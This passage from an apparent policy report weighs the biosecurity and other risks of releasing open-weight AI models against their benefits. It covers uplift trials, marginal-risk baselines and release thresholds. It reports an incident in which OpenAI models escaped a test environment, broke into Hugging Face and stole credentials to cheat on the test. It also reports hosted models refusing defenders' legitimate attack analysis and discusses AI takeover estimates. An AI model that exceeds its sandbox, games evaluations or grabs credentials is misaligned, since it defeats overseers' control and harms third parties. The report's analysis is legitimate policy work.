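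Refusals hardly affected these scores. Beam refused 4.9% of the World-Class Biology questions, the second-highest rate among the 13 models. The released versions' scores are therefore close to what the models would get with refusals removed. They don't show the worst case, because nobody had fine-tuned the models to do better at biology.

All of these are the developer's own tests. Outside testing of biology in open-weight models is patchier. SaferAI, a non-profit, set GLM-5.2 hacking and biology tasks and found that it trailed two leading hosted models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by a few months, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Kimi K3 has the highest scores on two of the four tests in the table, but the biology scores above come from the developer of a competing model. The *UK AISI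 / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the joint British and American government test described earlier, covered hacking and does not show whether the model could help with a biological weapon.

Beam's developer rated the model's effect on biological weapons risk as "Limited", citing these tests and some outside evaluations. Yet the *Beam Model Technical Report* accepts that the VCT measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. If high scores cannot prove that a model is dangerous, they cannot show that its effect is limited either. Low scores are also weak evidence of safety, because unlearning can lower them without removing the knowledge. Refusals are no more reliable. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a test of AI-written protein sequences in which a model's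 tendency to refuse was a poor guide to how hazardous its sequences were.

### Novices at the computer

In an uplift trial, some participants get the model, others get only the internet, and researchers compare how well they do. Zhang and colleagues ran such a trial with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten of them, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without. The other 47, who had a scientific background and could program, worked on longer computer tasks, with a limit of up to 13 hours for the longest. Each of the 47 was assigned to work either with AI or without it.

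Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, a factor of about three and a half. The trial's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. The gain was larger on the tests closest to biosecurity. Scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on the VCT, above the expert virologists' score, and from 10.4% to 41.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Experts still outscored novices with AI in general molecular biology.

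The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices using AI scored 25.3%. Novices checked answers they should have accepted, or did not know how to use the model well. Practice might close some of this gap, so the trial may understate what a determined user could achieve.

AI made no clear difference on one long virology problem, where novices scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper the problem was based on, and they suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage. If so, much of a model's help consists of finding the right source. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions for this problem, so the result is weak evidence.

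Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards, even though they used hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This weakens the case for treating open weights as a separate danger, at least for models of that period. Anthropic has since added much stricter biology filters to its most capable models, and someone running a downloaded open-weight model would not face those filters.

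The trial has the usual problems of a small study. Participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected their effort, and some had experience testing language models, which ordinary beginners lack. The trial also tested only work done on a computer, not laboratory work.

### Novices at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on hands-on work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

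Seventy-seven randomly chosen participants could use leading AI models and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the results are compatible with AI dividing the success rate by four, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

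Other measures suggested that AI gave a small benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

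The trial was easier than a real attack in some respects and harder in others. It supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Half of the participants had a background in biological subjects. All of this made success easier than it would be for an isolated beginner. But participants could not study between sessions, they had only four hours of training in using AI, and the models date from mid-2025. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case.

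### Why a high score can go with little uplift

AI helped a lot with tasks on a computer but little with laboratory work. Better technology does not explain the difference, because both trials used models of the same generation. One reason is that benchmark questions are written by experts, who know which details matter and how to ask about them. A beginner whose cells are dying may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong.

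Hong and colleagues saw this in the DNA assembly task. The models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents, and the participants could not tell that they were wrong. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones. Those who used the models more did not do better at growing cells either.

Some of the missing skill is also hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to handle a sample without contaminating it. Models can interpret photographs, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded one. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see AI as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

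A benchmark awards a point for each correct answer, but a laboratory procedure can fail because of one mistake. Good advice on most steps may greatly raise a model's score and still leave the final product unusable.

Benchmarks are more useful for deciding which models need further testing than for judging how dangerous a model is. A model that scores poorly on virology questions, even after fine-tuning, is unlikely to help much with virology work. One that scores well might help, but finding out requires a trial in which people use it.

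### What experts expect

Bench trials are slow and expensive, so policymakers often rely on expert opinion instead. The bench trial provides a rare opportunity to check that opinion against results. In a companion study, specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, estimated how many participants would complete the core tasks. They expected 12% to do so without AI and 27% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it.

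The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work would be for everyone. Their estimate of AI's effect is harder to dismiss, because they expected AI to multiply success by 2.25 and the trial could not exclude an effect of that size. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters also tend to overestimate effects in social science experiments, which is a reason to discount such forecasts but not to ignore them.

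Surveys of opinion are less informative. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed more than 100 national security experts, and 70% thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They thought the main danger was that AI lowers barriers for less skilled groups and states. The 70% is the share of experts who hold this view, not the probability of an attack, and "meaningfully" could mean anything from a slight increase to a very large one.

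AI companies' own judgments need similar care. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. In February 2026 Anthropic likewise could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might assist a state weapons programme with moderate resources. This uncertainty is a sensible reason for caution when the harm would be so great, but a regulator who treats it as a finding that the model does help will overstate the evidence.

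### Recorded cases

The trials recruited volunteers, who had no wish to harm anyone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes five real-world cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic believed it was the first company to publish such evidence from its own platform.

| Research | What Claude did |
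|---|---|
| A grant application to alter the chikungunya virus, for work at a military institute | A filter blocked the original requests; Claude later helped to edit research papers |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Weeks of help with planning, data analysis and writing, all from weaker models |
| A grant application on how the virus family that includes smallpox evades the immune system | Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour |
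| A catalogue of venom toxins and a system for optimising them, with painkillers as a stated aim | Helped to build both, largely without interference from the filters |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with design work and with progress reports that kept the agents' identities vague |

All five cases involved people in regions where Anthropic does not offer its service, and they used intermediaries or other disguises to reach it. In the chikungunya case, the operators of a platform for life scientists used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operators returned within days.

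These were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. It presents the cases as evidence that institutions linked to states of concern do dual-use research (work that could serve medicine or weapons) and want to use American models for it. It does not present the cases as evidence of an imminent threat that Claude has made worse. In a separate review of 30 days of activity linked to such institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

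Outside experts interpret the cases differently. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who saw the findings before publication, called them "chilling", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. *Anthropic report*, by the physician Céline Gounder (2026), quotes a more cautious view from Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University. Koblentz points out that there are good reasons to study the pathogens because they already cause disease in parts of the world. Military institutes also do research to protect their own troops, he notes. Disguised access might indicate a secret programme, or only that scientists wanted the best tools for their careers. To tell the difference, he would want to see the researchers' publications, funding and other evidence of a weapons programme.

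Koblentz's reading fits the published facts better, since Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions and nobody outside the company can check further. The cases are still useful for judging who might benefit. The users were trained people, not beginners following instructions, and at least some had access to a laboratory. Claude saved them time on planning, analysis and writing. Anthropic judged that the help the bird flu researcher received was mostly clerical, partly because its filters kept the work on weaker models.

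A company can collect such cases only because it sees what its users do. If the same scientists had run an open-weight model on their own machines, there would be no record. So the lack of reported cases involving downloaded models is not evidence that nobody misuses them.

### Whether hands-on skill is the real limit

Sceptics of AI-enabled bioterrorism argue that lack of information was never the main obstacle, and the bench trial is their best evidence. More than nine in ten participants failed even though they had a free laboratory, the right materials in stock, a harmless virus and eight weeks of paid time. AI did not measurably change that. A real attacker would also have to find a laboratory and supplies in secret, work with something that could kill them, and then produce and release it. A model can help little with most of this. On this view, a rule on model weights would restrict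 the part of the problem that matters least, and governments should concentrate on materials and laboratories.

A trial of mid-2025 models is still some guide to those of late 2026, even though models improve quickly. The models in the trial already beat virologists on written questions, so higher scores on such questions would not by themselves make a beginner more capable. Progress would matter on the things that held the participants back, such as designing DNA without errors, spotting a mistake from a photograph, or running automated laboratory equipment. There are signs of progress in DNA design. Models in the bench trial often got sequences wrong, while three open-weight models in the November 2026 tests passed every attempt at fragment design. The tasks were different, so the comparison only hints at improvement.

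The other reply is that a null result in the lab can be compatible with a serious increase in risk, because successful attacks are rare. Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected number of deaths is 10,000. If a model doubled each person's chance, it would add 10,000 expected deaths, but a trial of 153 people could not detect the change.

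The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumed chance of one in 100,000, which nobody has measured. If a lone beginner cannot get past one of the steps, the chance is zero, and doubling it still gives zero. The argument is much stronger for people who already have most of what an attack needs and lack one thing that a model can supply. A biology graduate with laboratory experience is closer to that position than the novices in the trials. They can ask precise questions, recognise a bad answer and act on a good one.

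The published evidence is thinnest for people with some training. Both 2026 trials recruited novices, and Anthropic's cases involve trained scientists but have no comparison group. A regulator who could commission only one new study should repeat the bench trial with people who have some training, using the best open-weight model available with its safeguards removed. The evidence so far supports a real gain in knowledge and planning and a small, uncertain gain at the bench for beginners, but it gives no reliable figure for trained people.

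## Estimating how much risk a release adds

The marginal risk of a release is the risk with the release minus the risk without it. Suppose the chance of a serious biological attack next year is 1% if a developer publishes a model and 0.9% if it doesn't. The release then adds a tenth of a percentage point, or 1,000 expected deaths that year if such an attack would kill a million people. Nobody can observe both futures, so at least one of the two risks is always an estimate.

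*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, because percentages can mislead. A 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. The release in the example raises the risk by about 11%, which means little to a regulator who doesn't know the starting level.

Companies mostly work with marginal risk because total risk is even harder to measure. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) that catastrophes are too rare to give reliable probabilities, but testers can often tell which of two models would help an attacker more. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to quantify marginal risk. Analysts break an attack into steps and estimate each one for a world without language models, using historical frequencies, incident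 reports and expert judgment. They then estimate how much a model would change each step. This works better for hacking, which has a long record of incidents, than for biological attacks, where analysts rely heavily on experts. The experts who forecast the results of the bench trial overestimated how many novices would succeed, with or without AI.

### The 2024 framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the comparison into a procedure for judging open-weight models:

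1. Name the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. The biosecurity study had not established how much risk existed before open-weight models, or shown that the models added to it. Kapoor and colleagues also cited two studies in which a language model gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information an attack would need, and they doubted that information was the main obstacle. Several of them worked for organisations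 with a stake in openness, including Meta and Hugging Face, though they did not write on their employers' behalf.

The framework can count for or against openness. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it to be considerable for fake sexual images, because people could adapt open-weight image models to depict a particular person and the available defences were weak.

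The US government took a similar approach in July 2024. NTIA, the agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, counted a risk from open weights as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from hosted models, the risk from other technologies such as search engines, and the risk from open-weight models already in circulation. NTIA (2024) called for monitoring open-weight models but not for mandatory restrictions.

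NTIA also cautioned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another one that is equally unsafe. It added that because researchers mostly study models that are already out, evidence that would justify a restriction may arrive only after the release. A government that waits for proof before restricting open weights can therefore act only on the next model.

### What has changed since 2024

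The finding that AI models add little to what people can already find on the internet is out of date for work done at a computer, where AI made novices much more accurate. There is still reason to doubt that information was the main obstacle, because novices gained little from AI in the laboratory.

The alternatives available to an attacker have also changed. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reasonably warned against assuming that hosted models were safer, because their safeguards were easy to bypass. Some hosted models now have much stricter biology filters, so downloading an equally capable model without filters would help an attacker more than it would have then. But the open-weight models already in circulation are also far more capable, so each new one seems to add less risk.

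Estimates of marginal risk can go out of date quickly. The low 2024 rating for software flaws assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not shift dramatically as models improved. In October 2026, after a run of critical security flaws became public, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, wrote in an essay titled *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that people saw that month as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. That observation was about AI in general and does not show how much open weights contributed, but a regulator would now need to recheck the 2024 rating before relying on it.

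### Choosing the baseline

Developers measure marginal risk against different baselines. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI compared company policies as of October 2025. Amazon's policy compares a model with tools such as internet search. Microsoft's baseline includes open-weight models that people can already download. Meta's policy treats a model as critical only if the attack would not happen without that particular model, so a dangerous model with a close substitute could avoid that classification. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers' baselines remain inconsistent.

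As an illustration, suppose a developer wants to publish a model that would bring the yearly chance of a successful biological attack to 1%. Suppose also that a hosted model of equal ability already exists and that a successful attack would kill a million people.

| Baseline | Yearly chance without the release | Added by the release | Expected deaths added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 0.10% | 0.90 points | 9,000 |
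| Hosted model whose safeguards stop nine attackers in ten, who then use web search | 0.19% | 0.81 points | 8,100 |
| Best open-weight model already public | 0.98% | 0.02 points | 200 |
| Hosted model whose safeguards stop nobody | 1.00% | 0 | 0 |

The developer and a critic could both truthfully report very different figures. The developer could say that the release raises the risk by 2% compared with the best open-weight model, and the critic could say that it raises the risk tenfold compared with web search. Although they agree about what the new model can do, they disagree about what to compare it with.

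The comparison with hosted models depends on how many attackers get past the safeguards. Safeguards hardly hindered the novices in the computer trial, so the bottom row was nearly right for those models. Stricter filters move the answer towards the second row. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that had no refusals, which in effect assumes that everyone could jailbreak the hosted model. This is a useful limiting case, but it understates the risk an open release adds if safeguards stop some attackers, or if providers catch some later and close their accounts.

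A decision about releasing one model, with everything else fixed, should compare it with whatever each attacker would otherwise use. Here that seems to be the existing open-weight model, so the release would add almost no risk if attackers know the existing model can help them, can switch to it easily, and would gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two assumptions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

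In the example, suppose half of the would-be attackers don't know about the existing model and use only web search, but all of them would hear about the new one. The chance of an attack without the release is then 0.54%, and the release adds 0.46 percentage points, or 4,600 expected deaths a year. That is 23 times the earlier figure, although neither model has changed. A well-known, easy-to-run model can therefore add considerable risk even when an obscure model that is nearly as capable is already available.

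A general rule needs a different baseline because it governs a series of releases. The baseline should include models that are already public when the rule starts, since nobody can withdraw them, but not models that the rule could have stopped. If regulators add each release they approve to the baseline for the next one, they are measuring the rule against a baseline that already includes the risk from releases it allowed.

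### How small steps accumulate

If a rule permitted any release that raised the risk by no more than 10% above its current level, ten releases that each added 10% would all pass. Because the increases compound, the risk would end up at about 2.6 times its starting level, and the tenth release would add more than twice as much risk as the first. If the rule instead capped the total increase at 25% above a fixed starting level, the third release would fail because it would bring the total increase to 33%.

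Bengio and colleagues also argue in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial rise even if each release appears acceptable. They cite Alaga and Chen, who distinguish a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen warn that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make every model look safe while the combined danger becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparing each open release with the previous one "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

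The 10% figure is an assumption, and some releases will add no risk. But new open-weight models appear often enough for the accumulated risk to matter within a few years, and the models in circulation only become more capable. Nobody can recall published weights, so the total risk falls only if defences improve or attackers lose interest.

Competition can speed this up. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety policies referred to competitors' models when judging marginal risk. Anthropic and OpenAI both reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's conditions for doing so included announcing the change and staying more protective than the competitor. Anthropic said it would press the US government to regulate. Even so, the least careful company could set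 the standard for the others.

Williams and colleagues compare this with someone who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can say that the worker would have developed the cancer even without the exposure at that mine. Some courts would still hold all five operators liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harm they caused together.

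### The best reply from defenders of marginal analysis

Defenders of marginal analysis can answer that the risk accumulated from earlier releases does not change what blocking a new one achieves. Blocking a tenth model leaves the other nine in circulation. If the tenth adds 0.02 points of risk, blocking it prevents 0.02 points, however high the total has become, and users lose any benefits it offers. On this view, a high total is a reason to spend more on vaccines or on screening DNA orders.

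Defences can also improve between releases, which is why Kapoor and colleagues made them a separate step. If better defences cut the risk by about 9% after each release, they would cancel out all ten increases. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, points out that a fixed baseline could also hold back the developers who respect it while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

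This is a good answer for a developer acting alone, which can't undo what others have published. It is less convincing for governments writing a common rule, because they could have stopped the earlier releases too. The hope that defences will keep up also needs checking, and a regulator who looks only at the risk added by the latest release will not notice if defences fall behind. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A regulator could ask every applicant for figures on how much the model adds to the risk from tools available today and how far the total risk has risen since a fixed date.

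### Counting the benefits

Deciding whether to publish a model requires weighing the benefits of its release against the risks, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no way to do this. NTIA proposed counting only the risks and benefits that a release adds. If a nearly identical open-weight model is already available, a new one adds little risk but also little benefit. Advocates of a release can't fairly measure its risks relative to the latest open-weight model but its benefits relative to having no open-weight models.

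Safety research is one of the clearest benefits of releasing weights. Researchers who want to know how a model works internally often need its weights, and they can't repeat an experiment on a hosted model that its provider has retired. Most of what outsiders know about tamper resistance comes from open-weight models. However, many of those experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, so they support publishing capable small models more than publishing the most powerful ones.

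Privacy is another benefit, especially for hospitals and banks, and open weights also help smaller firms compete. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million in rented computing power at early 2024 prices, which a firm avoids by downloading the weights. The effect on competition has limits because open-weight models do little to reduce the dominance of a few chip makers, and their developers usually can't learn from users' conversations as the provider of a hosted model can.

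For poorer countries, open weights may be the only practical way to run a capable model under their own control. Gomes cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud computing regions, and that 30 of those countries offer the specialised chips that AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China about 15%. A country that can't train its own model can download an open-weight one and adapt it to local languages or public services.

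Gomes argues that restrictions push people towards unsupervised channels, citing a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people work around limits on technology they want for ordinary purposes, but not that limiting a few models with dangerous biological abilities would produce more attackers. The models that Gomes expects poorer countries to run on conventional servers are also small, so a narrow biosecurity rule might not cover most of them.

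Even Anthropic, which sells hosted models, accepts much of the case for openness. In a July 2026 post, Amodei wrote that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good" and that the company had never advocated banning open weights. The dispute is therefore mainly about the most capable models, and the benefits at stake depend on what a rule would remove. Users would lose the whole model if a rule forbade publication, but would keep nearly everything else if it only made developers filter out virology data first.

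### Open weights in defence

The best recent example of a defensive benefit comes from hacking. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into the hosting site Hugging Face and stole credentials that gave it access to several internal systems. The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI, they had gained internet access during a test and were looking for information to help them cheat on it.

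Hugging Face's staff needed to reconstruct an attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they first sent the material to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026) names Anthropic's Opus and Fable among the models that refused, and Open Source For You (2026) adds OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI in China, on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it sent none of the stolen credentials outside the company.

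The case quickly became part of the American policy debate. Fortune reported that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's lead official on AI, argued there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Its caution is somewhat more credible because its business depends on open models.

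Afterwards, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders access with fewer restrictions. A similar programme could provide some of the defensive value of open weights if defenders join before they need it. But it would not have kept the stolen credentials inside Hugging Face, and members would still depend on a provider that could refuse them or lose permission to serve them.

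The lesson applies only partly to biology. Vaccine researchers and public health laboratories also run into filters meant for attackers, which they could avoid by using a model they control. But a security team can use AI to find a flaw and distribute a fix within hours, whereas a vaccine still has to go through trials and manufacturing. Biological defenders are also more likely to belong to known institutions, so they are easier to vet in advance. Open weights are therefore harder to replace in computer security than in biological defence.

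### Greenblatt's argument about which releases to oppose

In 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to estimate the harms and benefits of releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimated that releasing them would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world in which no such model is public and hosted models have good safeguards. Most of the expected deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he assumes killed about 30 million people.

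Greenblatt values these losses at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are that large. If nothing else mattered, he would consider such releases harmful. But he worries more about AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and seize power. He puts the chance of takeover at roughly 30%, and expects it and other AI dangers to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average across possible outcomes.

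He thinks open weights reduce that danger because researchers outside the AI companies can study and alter capable models, and because the public learns sooner what AI can do. He judges that this probably saves more lives than the biological attacks would take.

He does not campaign for such releases, because the benefit is too uncertain to justify the deaths. But he advises people who worry mainly about takeover not to campaign against them either, partly because open models are popular and the fight would lose political goodwill. He still wants them to press companies to keep their safety promises and describe the dangers honestly. He also wants developers to test these models properly, filter out virology data and support better screening of DNA orders.

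Greenblatt expects open release to become harmful once models can greatly speed up AI research or can survive and copy themselves without human help. He thinks it would probably also be harmful once they can speed up the development of new biological weapons. Even then, he is unsure that a campaign against open release would be worthwhile, because he doubts that large companies or governments would want to publish such models.

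### Testing Greenblatt's premises

The estimate of 100,000 deaths is rough, as Greenblatt says himself. He suggests that open weights would raise the yearly chance of a COVID-scale pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths, so reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points or a deadlier pandemic. The estimate also depends on how many competent people would attempt an attack, which nobody knows. The bench trial is a reason to lower the estimate for complete novices, but it provides little evidence about people with some training.

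His conclusion could hold despite a large error here, because he expects far more deaths from AI takeover and related dangers. Twenty per cent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion. Five years of biological attacks at 100,000 deaths a year would kill 500,000. To offset the attacks, open weights would only have to reduce the 1.6 billion by about one part in 3,000.

The same arithmetic means that a small change in the assumptions could reverse the conclusion. Greenblatt accepts that open weights also help outsiders build more capable AI, which he thinks is probably bad. If the net effect were to increase the danger of takeover by one part in 3,000, open weights would add as many deaths that way as through biological attacks. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so the conclusion rests on a judgment about whether open weights help or hurt overall. It also depends on how likely takeover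 is. If the chance were 1% instead of 30%, and the other deaths fell in proportion, open weights would have to cut the danger by about one part in 100 to offset the deaths from biological attacks.

The claim about safety research is also open to question, because much of that research uses small models. Greenblatt concedes that the benefit would be much smaller if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their models. Governments could require that access, which would provide part of the benefit without making the weights public.

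His baseline assumed that no open-weight model could significantly help amateurs. By late 2026, several had outscored expert virologists on written tests, though nobody has shown that they give amateurs that much help in practice. If they do, another similar release would add fewer deaths and less safety research than he estimated. Open-weight models may also be getting closer to his upper limits. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face showed some of the skills an AI system would need to survive without human help, and open-weight models have tended to catch up with hosted ones.

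Greenblatt's advice is for campaigners who have to choose which issues to campaign on. A government can do more than support or oppose a release. It can require developers to test a model and filter its training data before they publish it. Greenblatt favours both measures, so his argument counts against banning the release of such models but not against requiring those measures first.

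## Setting a threshold for release

So far, companies have mostly chosen their own release thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes voluntary commitments that require each signatory to set the thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". An international rule would need thresholds that apply to every company, and its drafters would first have to agree on what to measure.

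### What a threshold can measure

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Cost to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large new models, before anyone has tested them | Small models with dangerous skills; the effects of data filtering, fine-tuning and tools | Almost nothing |
| Absolute capability | Any model that can do a named dangerous thing, whatever rivals have released | Whether people can already get the same help elsewhere | High, if it requires trials with people |
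| Capability relative to other models | A model that moves ahead of what people can already get | A dangerous level that many models have reached | Moderate, but testers must repeat it as rivals improve |
| Residual risk after safeguards | In principle, everything that affects the danger | Whatever the estimate leaves out | Highest, and it relies on expert judgment |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the developer can estimate it before training starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025, set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Such thresholds spare small developers a lot of testing. Özcan and colleagues point out that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight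 text models in mid-2025 were about 400 times as large as others, so one set of duties would hardly suit them all.

But compute is a poor guide to what a model has learned. The filtered and unfiltered models in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments used about the same compute, yet the unfiltered ones had far more knowledge of dangerous biology. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, that is roughly 2 × 10²² operations, less than 1/400 of the European threshold.

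An absolute capability threshold, such as OpenAI's "High" level, specifies something a model must not be able to do. Written tests can't show that a model has crossed such a threshold, and trials with people are expensive. In the bench trial, 6.6% of novices without AI succeeded. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 640 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, and a regulator could not run one for every release.

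A relative threshold avoids this expense, because testers only have to give the same questions to several models. Governments also don't have to agree on how much risk is acceptable. But the threshold rises whenever somebody publishes a more capable model, so risk can accumulate even if every release passes.

Residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, is closest to what a regulator wants to know. For an open-weight model, only safeguards built into the weights count. Tse and colleagues warn that this makes estimates more uncertain than for a hosted model, and that the usual tests can make these safeguards look more durable than they are.

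### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 uses residual risk. It applies to general-purpose open-weight models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match the best available, and it takes its limits from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Red lines are unacceptable outcomes. Yellow lines are early warnings that call for stronger safety measures. Much of the earlier framework assumed that a developer could restrict access, monitor use and withdraw a model, so Tse and colleagues had to work out how much more caution an open release needs. They ask reviewers to weigh four factors:

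- Deployment environment is where and how people run the model. A provider can keep this fairly constant for a hosted model, but people can run a downloaded one in any country and build it into any other system.
- Threat source is whoever or whatever could cause harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users who rely on published jailbreaks, skilled developers who can fine-tune on one machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's. A public release reaches them all at once.
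- Enabling capability is what the model makes possible without safeguards. Reviewers should judge it by the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of the model through fine-tuning, with particular attention to abilities an attack cannot do without.
- Societal resilience is a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover. In biology this includes mandatory checks by DNA suppliers on what their customers order.

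A release crosses the threshold when the combined risk from environment, threat source and capability exceeds what resilience can absorb. There is no formula for this, and Tse and colleagues want one overall judgment instead of a separate pass mark for each factor.

Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight models need lower capability thresholds than hosted ones. Suppose a provider's safeguards stop nine attackers in ten. To cause as much harm as an open-weight model, the hosted model would then have to give each remaining attacker ten times as much help. The case for different thresholds therefore depends on how well hosted safeguards work, and Tse and colleagues concede that customers can override some of them through fine-tuning services.

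A regulator who adopts the argument could also count the same risk twice. Tse and colleagues apply the lower threshold to a model's capability as released. If testers have instead fine-tuned the model to bring out its most dangerous capabilities, their results already include the effect of removing refusals, and lowering the threshold for that reason would count it again. The loss of monitoring and account bans would still justify a lower threshold.

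The reviewers place the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously altered copies, and the developer may publish the weights with documentation and a way for users to report problems. In the yellow zone, risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting sites take extra measures. The developer can release the model in stages, give access to vetted people, or offer a hosted version while it considers publishing the weights. A model that crosses a red line is in the red zone, and the developer suspends or postpones its release until a new evaluation. If reviewers move a model to the red zone after its release, society's wider defences are the only remaining protection.

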